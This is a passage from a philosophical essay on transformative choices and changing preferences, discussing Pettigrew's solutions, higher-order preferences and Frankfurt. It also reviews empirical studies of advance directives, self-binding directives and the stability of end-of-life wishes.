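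Harsanyi proposed that people use empathy. In Pettigrew's version, Aneri ranks pairs of an outcome and a friend, such as being Ben with one job or Camille with another. She has to rank Ben's outcomes as Ben does and Camille's as Camille does, which makes her deferential about each of them, but she must also rank Ben's outcomes against Camille's. If she did the same with her own possible selves, she would have the ranking of option-preference pairs that the philosopher lacks. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this in the cases that trouble them most. He isn't sure he could compare losing his job as he is now with being a parent whose child has lost a job, and L. A. Paul argues that such empathy is impossible.

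Even perfect empathy might not settle which of two lives is better. Greaves and Lederman take an example from John Broome about Olga, who values intellectual achievement more than money, and Neil, who values money more. Both can understand that an academic who loves learning is better off in a university and that a banker who loves money is better off in a bank. But Olga would rather be the academic who loves learning, and Neil would rather be the banker who loves money. Harsanyi believed that they would agree if the description of each life included everything that caused the person's preferences. Greaves and Lederman reply that Olga's and Neil's upbringings also shaped how they rank these fuller descriptions.

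Olga and Neil have the same conditional preferences but rank the attainable pairs in opposite ways, as the philosopher did in the two tables. The philosopher's possible selves could disagree in the same way. She might rank the contented philosopher above the contented fiddler in Oxford and do the reverse in Sweden.

Pooling the rankings of several selves creates a further problem if those selves aren't deferential. Suppose the philosopher and the fiddler would each rather live in a city than a village, but each thinks the other would be better off in a village. Suppose also that both rank the philosopher in a village above the fiddler in a city, and the fiddler in a village above the philosopher in a city. If we let each self decide what is better for her and accept any ranking on which they agree, as seems reasonable, then the philosopher in a city is better off than the philosopher in a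 village, who is better off than the fiddler in a city, who is better off than the fiddler in a village, who is better off than the philosopher in a city. Greaves and Lederman use a circle of this kind to argue that anyone who bases comparisons of well-being on such rankings should require people to be deferential about one another.

Pettigrew also looks for something that a person values equally before and after the change. Aneri likes chocolate ice cream more than vanilla, and joining the police won't affect that. The two flavours would fix a common scale if each kept its utility, but they don't, because the utility of eating ice cream depends on what else is true when she eats it. Once she is a police officer, she is certain that she will be eating chocolate ice cream as a police officer, and she values that more than she used to.

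The amount by which her day is better with chocolate than with vanilla might stay the same. This would give her two selves a common unit but no common zero, which would be enough to settle a choice like Erik's but not hers.

Bykvist's distinction between favouring a life, disfavouring it and being neutral about it might supply the zero. If being neutral about her life meant the same for Aneri as a police officer as it does now, she could give that attitude a utility of 0 in both cases and use ice cream to set the unit. Pettigrew would probably resist this, because he thinks two people can both find something unimportant yet assign it different utilities. But his example is whether the tree outside someone's door is an ash or an oak, and not caring which it is is different from being neutral about a whole life. On Bykvist's account, someone who is neutral about her life is neither glad nor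 sad about it, and isn't motivated to keep it or to escape it. This attitude is at least plausibly the same in different selves.

Pettigrew's own solution relies on matching intervals. A person compares how much her attitude to one thing has changed with how far apart two things used to be for her. Suppose that today the philosopher gives the Oxford life 6 and the fiddler's life 4. After some years in Sweden, she might judge that the fiddler's life has risen in her estimation by the size of the old gap between the two, and that the Oxford life has fallen by the same amount. On her original scale, she would then give the fiddler's life 6 and the Oxford life 4. These two values fix the zero and the unit of her new scale. She could have made the same kind of judgement if she had gone to Oxford. Each possible self would be comparing herself with the woman who made the choice, so no one needs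 to live both lives.

A judgement about how far something has risen in one's estimation already compares two selves, so Pettigrew relies on people's ability to make such comparisons without explaining it. People do make these judgements, for example that they care about their work half as much as they once did, but they make them after the change and from memory. The philosopher has to predict what she would say then, perhaps by asking fiddlers who used to be academics.

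Even if Olga succeeds and learns that she would favour her life in Sweden more strongly than her life in Oxford, she doesn't have a present value for either pair unless she also lets the strength of those future attitudes decide what each life is worth to her now. She might refuse to do that. She could accept that she would love her life as a banker more than she now loves academic work, and still not want that life.

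### An aim that never changes

A person could avoid comparing the strengths of her different preferences if they all served a single aim. Pettigrew calls this the Unchanging Utility Solution. On this view, a person's values never really change, only the things that serve them, as with Erik and bodily pleasure.

A constant aim can settle choice-induced cases too. If Pettigrew's brother learns to like broccoli, he will eat it with pleasure; otherwise he will go on avoiding it and enjoy other food. He has a different preference set in each outcome, but if all he wants from a meal is enjoyment, he can value coming to like broccoli by comparing how much enjoyment each outcome contains.

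For a choice like Aneri's, the natural candidate is getting what she prefers at the time. Pettigrew thinks this proposal survives the objection that preferring something is a way of valuing it, so her values will change after all. For each moment of a possible life, she can still ask how far her situation at that moment gives her what she then prefers, add up the results, and choose the life with the highest total.

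He objects that this counts the wrong things. Suppose Chinara's novel takes her two years to write. There is never a month in which she both has a finished novel and wants one, so the book adds nothing to her total, and giving up even a small pleasure to write it would make writing it the worse choice. Yet she would spend those two years working towards something she values, and Pettigrew thinks that is enough to make writing it rational.

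In a footnote, Pettigrew considers the reply that Chinara could count how much, at each moment, she values her life as a whole, including what happens later. She would then favour the life with the finished book during all twenty-four months of writing, and could rationally write the book. Pettigrew does not object to this version, because it is a special case of his own theory in which every self gets equal weight. Chinara's attitudes at particular times still change, but the sum or average of them that she uses to make decisions stays constant.

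But this version requires Aneri to add up utilities from selves with different preferences, so she again needs a common scale. The original version had the same problem less obviously, because she would have had to know whether a police officer who likes conformity gets more of what she prefers than a conservation officer who likes some independence. Pleasure can be compared across changes of taste, at least roughly, because a person feels it. But getting what she prefers isn't something further in her life that she could measure separately from her preferences.

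Pettigrew also objects that the solution makes it too easy to abandon one's values. It gives Aneri's present values no special weight, so if police work would satisfy her later preferences even slightly better than conservation satisfies her present ones, she has to join the police, however much the job would change her. He asks what it would mean to value something if you would give up your values whenever that got you more of what you had come to want. He doesn't think present values should always take priority, though, because people need to be able to escape them.

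The version in the footnote does count her present attitude to police work, but may give it little weight. Suppose that as a police officer she would give the job a utility of only 5.1. The equally weighted average of this and the 3 she gives it now is 4.05, less than the 5 for conservation. But an unweighted average over time has to include every year of her career. If she has her present values for one year and a police officer's for thirty, joining the police scores (3 + 30 × 5.1) ÷ 31, or about 5.03, and she should join after all. The longer she expects to live with her new values, the less her present attitude affects the result.

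## Ranking the preferences themselves

The philosopher choosing between Oxford and Sweden may already have a second-order preference, which is a preference about which preferences to acquire. If she would rather be a person who loves fiddling than one who loves philosophy, it seems natural for her to choose on that basis.

In *Big Decisions* (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit discusses choices of this kind and compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for subatomic particles or outer space. She suggests that decision theory may likewise suit ordinary decisions but not very small or very big ones. A big decision importantly and irreversibly changes a person's "rationality base", the beliefs and desires she draws on when she decides. As Oxford University Press (2021) explains on its blog, such a decision is difficult to evaluate because a person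 has to weigh its pros and cons from her current outlook, which the decision will change.

In a footnote, Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. Eventually he had a child and became boring too, but he was happy. She thinks second-order preferences are crucial to understanding this story. Beforehand, the man preferred not to have a parent's preferences. Afterwards he had them, and he seems to have approved of having them. She leaves open whether he chose rightly and asks who is raising that question, who is answering it, and on whose behalf.

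### The Utility of Utility Solution

Pettigrew credits Ullmann-Margalit with something close to what he calls the Utility of Utility Solution. A first-order utility measures how much a person values a way the world might be, leaving aside what she would value in that world. A second-order utility measures how much she values having a particular set of first-order utilities. Someone who enjoys *The X Factor* might wish he enjoyed Handel instead, but also hate himself for this snobbery and wish he were at peace with his tastes. That last wish is third-order, and Pettigrew thinks anything higher is a little far-fetched.

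His main example is a man deciding whether to adopt a child. The man prefers to remain childless, but he would like to be someone who prefers being a parent. He expects to prefer parenthood if he adopts and to keep preferring childlessness if he doesn't. According to the rule, he should adopt.

Pettigrew gives the rule in two versions. In the simple version, a person chooses the option that will give her the first-order utilities she would most like to have. In the weighted version, which he suggests may be better, she considers how each option rates on every set of first-order utilities she could come to have. She multiplies each rating by the second-order utility of having that set, and chooses the option with the highest total. With two possible sets, u and v, the total for an option x is:

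W(x) = S(u) × u(x) + S(v) × v(x)

Here S stands for second-order utility. The two versions can disagree. Suppose the philosopher would like to have a fiddler's preferences, because she thinks they would make her less competitive:

| | Second-order utility of having them | Rating of Oxford | Rating of Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosopher's preferences | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Fiddler's preferences | 6 | 5 | 6 |

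By the simple version she should go to Sweden, because only Sweden will give her the fiddler's preferences. By the weighted version she should go to Oxford, which scores 4 × 10 + 6 × 5 = 70 against Sweden's 4 × 2 + 6 × 6 = 44. Oxford scores higher because she would care a great deal about where she lived if she had a philosopher's preferences, and hardly at all if she had a fiddler's. Oxford also wins, by 40 to 36, if she rates each life only by the preferences that come with it.

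The result of the weighted version depends on where she puts the zero of her second-order scale. If she subtracts 4 from both second-order utilities, they become 0 and 2, and she still prefers having the fiddler's preferences by the same amount. But Oxford now scores 2 × 5 = 10 and Sweden 2 × 6 = 12, so she should go to Sweden after all. To use this version, she would need to say what it means for a preference set to have a value of zero and to measure both sets of first-order utilities in a common unit.

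The simple version avoids these measurements, but it ignores how well a person would live with her new preferences. Suppose a man would like to be someone who loves the sea. He will soon take it for granted if he moves to the coast, but he will long for it if he moves to a mountain village. By the simple version, he should move to the mountains. He could object that he wanted to love the sea while living beside it, but then he is ranking option-preference pairs, and someone who can already rank the pairs open to her doesn't need the rule. The philosopher had hoped her second-order preference would help her find such a ranking.

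In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a physician whose case is a problem for the weighted version. The physician treats drug addicts and wants to crave the drug himself, because he thinks he could help them more if he knew what the craving was like. But he has no wish to take the drug, and may even arrange things so that he can't. He has a second-order preference for having the craving, though his conditional preference, given the craving, is not to take the drug. In the weighted version, the more he wants the craving, the more weight the craving's ranking gets, and that ranking puts taking the drug first.

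Frankfurt distinguishes the physician's wish from a second-order volition, which is a wish that a certain desire be the one that moves you to act. A defender of the weighted version could use only second-order volitions as weights, and then the physician's craving would get no weight. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, develops a similar formal theory, in which a person would rather prefer x to y than y to x if she places more value on willingly giving up y for x than on giving up x for y. This gives second-order preferences a precise meaning, but it ranks acts of choosing, whereas the philosopher has to rank whole lives.

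### Giang and Gail

Pettigrew thinks the Utility of Utility Solution gives the right answer for a man called Giang, who values seriousness in everything: the books he reads, the films he watches, his career and his conversations. He places no value on frivolity. When his friends joke together, he knows he could join in and even enjoy it, but he thinks there are more serious things to discuss.

Yet Giang doesn't want to be like this. He doesn't want to give up his preference for seriousness, but he would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity slightly more. He thinks his friend Gail has the balance right, and he is sure that if he spends more time with her, his preferences will gradually match hers.

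An evening of jokes with Gail is a waste of time by Giang's first-order preferences but worthwhile by his second-order preferences, because of how it will change him. The second-order answer is convincing partly because he wants only to moderate a value, not to abandon it. He will also presumably still approve of Gail's balance once he shares it. If so, his second-order preference will be the same before and after the change, and he doesn't have to decide whether to consult his present or future self.

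### When the second-order preferences change too

The man who feared becoming boring was less fortunate, because his second-order preferences changed along with his first-order ones. Pettigrew thinks this often happens. A person may prefer to be childless and be glad to have that preference, yet know that as a parent she would prefer parenthood and be glad to have that preference instead. If she asks which preferences she would rather have, her answer will depend on the ones she has at the time.

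The opposite pattern is also possible. A childless man might prefer to remain childless but wish he wanted children. He might also know that if he became a parent, he would want to be one but wish he preferred being childless. Whichever he chooses, he will like his situation but wish he didn't.

The same kind of reversal can affect conditional preferences. If the philosopher's ideal is to live by her intellect and the fiddler's is to live for music, each self might value the four option-preference pairs like this:

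| Option-preference pair | Value to the philosopher | Value to the fiddler |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, with a philosopher's preferences | 10 | 1 |
| Oxford, with a fiddler's preferences | 6 | 4 |
| Sweden, with a philosopher's preferences | 4 | 6 |
| Sweden, with a fiddler's preferences | 1 | 10 |

The philosopher prefers Oxford given either set of preferences (10 against 4, and 6 against 1). She also prefers having a philosopher's preferences wherever she lives (10 against 6 in Oxford and 4 against 1 in Sweden). The fiddler prefers Sweden given either set and prefers having a fiddler's preferences wherever she lives.

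The philosopher would advise going to Oxford. If the person ended up in Sweden, the philosopher would advise trying not to be changed by it, and coming home even after growing to love fiddling. The fiddler would advise going to Sweden, letting it change them, and staying even if they kept their taste for philosophy. Each has considered having the other's preferences, and neither defers to them. Their first-order, conditional and second-order preferences all conflict.

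The two selves could look for a third-order preference to decide which second-order preference to follow. But that preference might reverse too, if the philosopher would hate to become someone who wanted a fiddler's preferences and the fiddler would be proud of it. Then they would need a fourth-order preference, and Pettigrew warns that this could lead to an infinite regress. In practice, few people have any fourth-order preferences, so the two selves would probably run out of preferences to consult before they found one they shared.

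### Does the higher level have authority?

Pettigrew sees no principled reason why a person's second-order preferences, even when stable, should always prevail over her first-order ones. He compares a conflict between the two levels to a conflict between beliefs. Someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C, but not that it is below 30°C, needs to change his mind, but he can give up either attitude or revise both. In the same way, Giang could learn to value frivolity or stop wanting to be like Gail.

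This objection makes it harder to explain why the rule is right about Giang. Pettigrew would have to say that Giang's wish to change is a good reason to see more of Gail, although such wishes don't take priority in general.

The comparison with beliefs is also imperfect. The two attitudes to the temperature can't both be correct, but Frankfurt's physician can coherently want a craving he doesn't have. Perhaps Giang is also coherent and has no conflict to repair. But that wouldn't give his second-order preference any more authority. If the two levels of preference can differ without anything being wrong, the difference alone is no reason to change the first-order preference.

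Second-order preferences come from reflection, but that may not be a reason to give them priority. Pettigrew accepts that reflection can remove irrationality, for example by showing someone that her preferences are circular. But if her preferences are already rational, it is hard to say what it would mean for reflection to improve them, since she might judge the result differently by her old values than by her new ones.

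Second-order preferences do not always come from careful reflection, either. Frankfurt himself says that people can form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. The man who wishes he preferred Handel might only want to impress his colleagues. If he changed his tastes, he might enjoy his evenings less, and it is doubtful that prudence requires him to try.

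David Strohmaier (2021), reviewing Pettigrew's book in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, suggests that higher-order utilities "deserve more than three pages", especially because they come up again in a later chapter, where Pettigrew argues that it is often reasonable for a person to give more weight to future selves whose values are closer to her present ones.

Giang's case supports the complaint. A future Giang with Gail's sense of balance is further from his present values than one who stays completely serious, so weighting by closeness gives less weight to the self he would like to become. Pettigrew treats closeness as one of several considerations, so he could let second-order preferences affect the weights too. But his theory, which averages the utilities of a person's different selves, would then look much like the weighted version of the rule he rejects.

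### Looking for a place to stop

A person could try to end the regress by finding a higher-order preference that stays the same whatever she chooses, and letting it decide. Her possible selves would then at least agree on the standard. But a preference that survives a large change is likely to be very general. Suppose the philosopher and the fiddler would both like to be at peace with their own tastes. This third-order preference is stable, but it doesn't favour either life, since each self already approves of her own preferences.

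A stable preference can be more specific than this and still be a bad guide. Perhaps the philosopher's parents taught her to be ashamed of wanting to be like a musician, and she would still feel ashamed after years in Sweden. The shame would count in favour of Oxford, but it may have lasted only because she never questioned it.

Frankfurt offers another way to stop. He describes an addict who wants to take a drug and also wants to refrain. The addict hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to refrain. Frankfurt says that by forming this second-order volition, the addict identifies with the desire to refrain and withdraws from the desire for the drug, so he can say that a force other than his own makes him take it.

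Frankfurt sees no theoretical limit to how many levels of desire a person can have. But he thinks she can end the series non-arbitrarily by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires. If she wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on her work, she can refuse to ask whether she wants to want this. Frankfurt says her commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, which leaves no question about her desires at those levels to settle.

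This is a plausible answer to the regress for one person at one time. It doesn't help with the philosopher and the fiddler, because each can be wholehearted. The philosopher's commitment to the intellect and the fiddler's commitment to music each settle every further question, but in opposite ways. Also, the addict has both desires at once and can take sides between them, whereas the philosopher does not yet have the fiddler's desires.

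According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt later understood identification in terms of decisions. He compares it to checking a sum repeatedly until you commit to an answer. If the philosopher is still undecided, she can't consult such a commitment, because she would create it by making the decision she wants help with. The notes also report the objection that what matters is what a person values, not her second-order desires. This objection fails if David Lewis was right to identify what we value with our second-order desires. But whether or not he was right, the philosopher and the fiddler would value different things.

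### Leaving it to the self who chooses

Perhaps the philosopher should follow her present second-order preferences because she is the one who has to choose. One of Pettigrew's arguments shows why it would be wrong to give all her selves an equal say. Imagine someone in an oppressive society who can either campaign for modest reforms or teach herself to approve of things as they are. Her past, present and future selves would each give the reformed society a utility of 3. Her past and present selves give the unreformed society 2, but her future self would give it 8 if she had taught herself to approve of it. If all her selves had an equal say, the unreformed society would average (2 + 2 + 8) ÷ 3 = 4, compared with 3 for the reformed one, so she should give up on reform and change her values. Pettigrew finds such conclusions intolerable.

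His remedy of giving less weight to selves with distant values also helps in the case of Fernando, who wants to bind himself to giving part of his pension to charity. The more extreme Fernando's later opposition becomes, the further it lies from his present values and the less it counts, so he doesn't have to give in to his later self merely because that self feels strongly.

But favouring the present self can give bad results too. In her 2022 review of Pettigrew's book, Susanne Burri reverses Fernando's values. Her character Fernanda would now like to spend 10% of her retirement savings on quirky portraits, but knows that once she retires she will prefer to give the money to charity. Weighting her preferences by closeness to her present self favours the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to say that the later preference is morally better and should count for more. The portraits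 also raise a separate worry about prudence, because Fernanda won't want them by the time she gets them.

Having the right to decide is also different from deciding well. If the fiddler later had a chance to return to Oxford, the choice would be hers, and her second-order preferences would favor staying where she was. Each woman would have authority over her own decision, but that wouldn't show which life was better for her.

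### Permitting both

The remaining possibility is that both lives are permissible. Whichever life the philosopher chooses, she will approve of it and of the preferences she has in it. That may seem enough to make either choice permissible, though not compulsory.

Pettigrew has examined a similar argument, "If I do this, I'll be glad I did it, so it's permissible." He objects with an example in which he chooses between a spy thriller and a romantic novel. Whichever he reads, he will get caught up in it and be equally glad he chose it. But he would much rather read the romantic novel now, so picking the thriller would be a mistake, even though he would be glad afterwards.

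In another of his examples, he has no present preference between a bleak book and a cheerful one. Reading the bleak book would lower his spirits so much that he would then give it a utility of, say, 2 and the cheerful one 1. After reading the cheerful book, he would give it 9 and the bleak one 6. Again, he would be glad of whichever choice he made, but Pettigrew thinks he should read the cheerful book, because 9 is more than 2.

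Requiring you to approve of your new preferences as well as your choice doesn't avoid these objections. A man who joins a cult may come to love its way of life and be proud of loving it, but this doesn't show that joining was prudent. The test can also be too strict. A man who would dislike his own preferences whether or not he had children would fail it either way, though he has to do one or the other.

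On a more cautious view, both options are permissible only if nothing else separates them. The philosopher and the fiddler can each endorse her own life at every level, but one may favour hers more strongly. If the fiddler would love her life and the philosopher would merely be content with hers, Bykvist would say that Sweden is better for her, whatever either thinks of the other's preferences.

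## Do people have such conditional attitudes?

Nora has imagined coming to love quiet and has decided where she would then want to live. Many people may never have asked themselves such a question. Others may have answers for only some changes, or their answers may vary over time. Even a firm answer can rest on a false idea of the person one would become.

Evidence about one of these problems may not resolve the others. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where patients sometimes write down what should happen to them if they later want something else.

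The usual document is an advance directive, in which a person who can still make medical decisions states which treatments she wants if she loses that ability. Most directives don't quite express a conditional preference, because their instructions depend on her health, as in "No resuscitation if I have advanced dementia", and not on what she comes to prefer. She may have assumed that once she had dementia she would have no view about resuscitation or would still have her current one, as the child who wants to be a firefighter assumes that her wish will last.

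### Asking clinicians to overrule a later refusal

Self-binding directives come closer. In one, a patient asks clinicians to treat her during a future episode of severe mental illness even if she refuses at the time. These directives are also called "Ulysses contracts", after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Dutch law has provided for them since 2008 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*). A patient who wants one has a conditional preference to overrule her later self. Given that she comes to refuse treatment, she now prefers to receive it.

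Bipolar disorder brings episodes of mania and depression, usually with periods of recovery between them. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed a survey that a British charity emailed to its members. Respondents read about a statement in which people say they want their care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness", and said whether they thought this was a good idea. Of 932 respondents with the disorder, 77% thought it was, 10% thought it wasn't, and nearly all the rest were undecided.

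Some of the 77% might not sign such a statement themselves, since a person can think it a good idea for others. The question also began with a remark that some people favour these statements, which may have encouraged agreement. Fewer than 6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, probably those with the most interest in planning ahead.

The respondents' reasons are more informative than the percentage. Gergel and colleagues studied explanations that 565 of them wrote in their own words. Most of the 565 had been in hospital for their mental health, and a third had been there against their will. Of those who supported self-binding, 89% wrote that illness distorts their thinking. One respondent explained that they want to die when depressed but not when well. Another had already given staff permission to detain them if necessary.

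These people had gone back and forth between two sets of preferences, often several times, and had formed a view of one while they had the other, so they didn't have to imagine having different preferences. This is good evidence that some people have conditional preferences before a researcher asks about them.

People's conditional preferences differed. Of the 65 people who rejected self-binding and gave reasons, 40% thought that what they want when they are ill is valid too. One of them enjoys mania, feels productive during it, and doesn't want treatment for it, but describes severe depression as far more destructive. Someone like this could defer to their manic self and overrule their depressed one without being inconsistent. So we can't infer a person's conditional preference about one change from their preference about another.

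The results also provide little evidence about ordinary changes of taste or values. Most supporters of self-binding reject their later refusal because they distrust the process that produces it, much as Parfit's nobleman distrusts the effects of wealth. Nora has no such reason to distrust a taste for quiet that comes with age.

Few people with bipolar disorder have put their wishes into a formal document. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, a review, cites two surveys in which 11% and 17% had made a formal statement requesting treatment, and 10% and 6% had made a formal refusal. A person can hold a preference without filling in a form, so these figures don't show that the others had no preference.

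Equally, people who sign a form may not intend it to overrule anyone. About a quarter of the older adults surveyed for *Knowledge Gaps in End-of-Life Care and Planning Options Among Older Adults*, a Swiss study, didn't know whether a doctor could overrule a refusal of treatment in a directive. One in ten wrongly believed that the doctor's decision took priority. Someone with that belief might sign a strict refusal and expect her doctors to treat it as advice.

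### How strictly people want their wishes followed

Researchers can also ask directly how binding a wish should be. In 1992, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway a doctor and a relative should have to override this answer if that were in the patient's best interests. Thirty-nine percent gave no leeway, 31% gave complete leeway, and the rest chose something in between.

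In *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013) put a similar question to 503 people aged 50 or over in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The respondents imagined that they could no longer make decisions and said whether they would want to take part in each of four dementia studies. They then said how much leeway a close relative should have to decide the opposite. Depending on the study, between 57% and 71% gave some or complete leeway.

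People were more willing to let a relative override their consent than their refusal. Among those willing to take part, 74–81% would let a relative keep them out, while only 36–43% of those unwilling to take part would let a relative enrol them.

Neither survey asked what should happen if the patient herself came to want the opposite. Patients give leeway to a relative or a doctor, who might use it because a better treatment has appeared. A mother could give her daughter complete leeway because she trusts her daughter to ignore whatever the mother says when confused. So the surveys show that many people don't want their present wishes treated as final, but not that they would defer to their later selves.

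Kim and colleagues also tested whether people would still give these answers after careful thought. They invited some respondents to spend a day hearing experts on dementia research and its ethics and discussing the subject in small groups. At the end of that day, this group gave more leeway for two of the four studies than people who only answered the surveys. A month later, it gave more leeway for one of those two studies and for a third. Leeway didn't fall for any study, and the researchers concluded that people's attitude to leeway is a reliable opinion.

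However, reliable opinions can be new. A day of talks and discussion can give people a view they didn't have before, and that view may last. The averages could also stay the same while individuals changed their minds in opposite directions.

### Answers that depend on the form

If people already had firm wishes, it shouldn't matter much which box on a form was already ticked. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly gave 132 seriously ill patients a directive with comfort-oriented care already ticked, one with life-extending care ticked, or one with nothing ticked.

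According to The Decision Lab's *How defaults increased comfort-oriented end-of-life care by 16%*, 77% of patients whose form had comfort care already ticked kept that choice, and 61% chose comfort when neither option was ticked. When life extension was already ticked, 57% kept it, so at most 43% chose comfort. The difference between 77% and 43% suggests that the ticked option determined the choice for at least a third of the patients. In Medical Xpress' *'Default' options influence patient choices in advance care directives, study shows* (2013), Halpern concludes that many patients have no deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care.

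Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, repeated the experiment with 179 patients with advanced cancer at a hospital in Shandong, China. When comfort care was already ticked on the form, 32.6% chose it, compared with 16.3% when the form listed comfort care first but had nothing ticked. When life extension was already ticked, 66% chose it. The size of this effect is uncertain, because 37.2% chose life extension on one unticked form and 58.1% on another that differed only in the order of the options. Each group had at most 50 patients, so chance may explain some of these differences.

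The Chinese patients also said whether their relatives must follow the directive or could decide for themselves. When the form came with comfort care already ticked, 30.2% said their relatives must follow it, compared with 6% when life extension was ticked. Part of the reason is that ticking comfort care in advance led more patients to choose it, and patients who chose it were about twice as likely to want their choice followed. Even so, the tick changed how many patients wanted their present wishes to overrule what others might later decide.

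This is the best evidence that people make up some of their answers when asked. It is also what we would expect if their preferences had gaps that they could fill in more than one way. A tick can fill such a gap without giving the patient any reason for her answer, and an answer reached this way is a poor guide to what is good for her.

Making up an answer isn't always bad, though. Someone who has never thought about dementia might spend an evening considering it and form a view that she would reach again on another evening and could explain to her family. That new view would still be her own. The patients in these two experiments might have formed such views with more time, and some probably had firm views already, since many rejected the option ticked for them.

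People who have lived through the change and come back often already have a conditional preference, as the reasons given by people with bipolar disorder suggest. People facing a change for the first time probably have only scattered attitudes, such as a horror of feeding tubes or trust in a particular daughter, and the wording of an interviewer's question is likely to influence how they turn these into an answer.

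### Do the answers last?

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies that asked a total of 5,711 patients about their wishes at least twice. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their wishes. In the better studies, the share who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each extra round of questions.

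That rise is partly a result of how the reviewers counted. They counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer once, even if she later changed it back, so more rounds gave her more chances to be counted as unstable. A careless answer could also put her in that group when her preference hadn't changed.

*Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) reports a Dutch study that followed more than 5,000 people with advance directives for six years and found almost no change in their end-of-life wishes. Every eighteen months, the researchers asked those who had been through a major event, such as an illness or a death in the family, whether it had changed their wishes. Each time, about 97% said their wishes were the same or had become stronger.

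These people had obtained their directives from two associations with strong and opposed views, one campaigning for a self-chosen death and the other Christian. They had probably thought harder about dying than most patients. They also judged for themselves whether their wishes had changed, and people often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. In the first association, between 6% and 10% of members who had been through such an event had altered or replaced their directive since the previous questionnaire, although fewer than 2% said their wishes had changed.

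Some wishes are more stable than others. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study of frail older people, only 61% gave stable answers about how important it was to extend their lives, but at least 80% did for each of five other aims, including comfort and independence. In *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) found that most research has been about particular treatments, and much less about what matters most to older people.

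None of this directly measures whether conditional preferences are stable. Suppose a man wants comfort care in January and life-extending care in June. In both months he may have thought, "Whatever I want when the time comes, do that." If so, his wish about treatment has changed, but his conditional preference to defer to his later wishes hasn't. To find out whether that preference lasts, researchers would have to ask him repeatedly what should happen if he came to disagree with his present wishes.

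### Margo's two wishes

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a patient called Margo in *Life's Dominion* (1993). She has serious and permanent dementia but seems happy. Suppose that years earlier she had asked doctors not to treat any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has such an illness and tells them she wants treatment.

Dworkin thought the earlier wish should prevail. He distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo can still enjoy her days, but he thought she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so the view she formed earlier still applies. On this account, following the directive respects her autonomy and is good for her.

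The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should focus on Margo as she is now. Margo may have known little about living with dementia when she signed the directive, and she now has an interest in continuing a life she enjoys. Dresser also doubted that the earlier Margo has authority over someone who has changed so much.

One important question is whether Margo can still care about anything in more than a passing way. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's disease still have values, even if they can't think about their lives as a whole. If Margo has such values, Dworkin's reason for ignoring her present wish is much weaker.

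Another question is whether the directive expresses an overruling conditional preference at all. The earlier Margo said what should happen if she had dementia, but not what should happen if she had dementia, was happy, and asked for treatment. Dworkin's argument requires that she meant the directive to cover that case too.

An experiment suggests that many people wouldn't mean it. For *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 1,445 American adults, none older than 51. Some first said whether they themselves would want treatment for a fatal but probably curable illness if they had already lost much of their mental ability. After watching a thirty-second nature video to suggest the passing of time, they read that they were now in their seventies, had Alzheimer's disease as well as the fatal illness, and wanted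 the opposite of what they had just chosen. Then they said whether they should receive treatment. Other participants did the same for their best friend or for a stranger.

| Whose treatment | Followed a later refusal | Followed a later wish for treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Their own | 54% | 59% |
| Their best friend's | 63% | 77% |
| A stranger's | 64% | 78% |

More than half of those deciding for themselves gave up, within minutes, a wish they had formed specifically for severe mental decline. They had taken the decline into account, but probably not the possibility that they would then ask for treatment. So doctors can't safely infer from "no treatment if I have dementia" that the patient also meant "even if I ask for it".

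But the majority was small. Between 41% and 46% kept to their original wish for themselves, which fits the view that reason doesn't require deference. People were also more willing to overrule their own later wishes than those of a friend or a stranger. A relative who tries to decide as the patient would have wanted may therefore defer to the patient's later wishes more often than the patient would have.

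Toomey and colleagues told participants that the later self was generally happy if it wanted treatment and generally depressed if it didn't. Some participants may have responded to the happiness or depression and would have paid less attention to the wish alone. Participants also said what should be done, which may differ from what they thought would be best for them.

Participants also said whether the person with Alzheimer's disease was still their "true self", who they really are deep down. About half of those considering their own future thought so. Among those who had originally refused treatment, participants who thought the true self remained were more inclined to grant the later patient's request. Among those who had originally wanted treatment for themselves, this judgement made no clear difference. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Advanced Care & Aging* (2022), Toomey suggests that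 what people care about is whether they are still themselves when the decision comes. His later results support this when the original decision was to refuse treatment, but not when it was to receive it.

Even if Margo's earlier preference covered her present request, it could have authority over her doctors without showing what is best for her. Diagonalism favours treatment if we consider only the years with dementia, because she likes that part of her life while living it. Bykvist's later account would also let the earlier wish affect how good her life is as a whole, so whether treatment is best for her would depend on how much weight that wish gets. Dworkin would give it nearly all the weight, but the survey can't show whether he is right, because it records only what people want.

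### Imagining the later self

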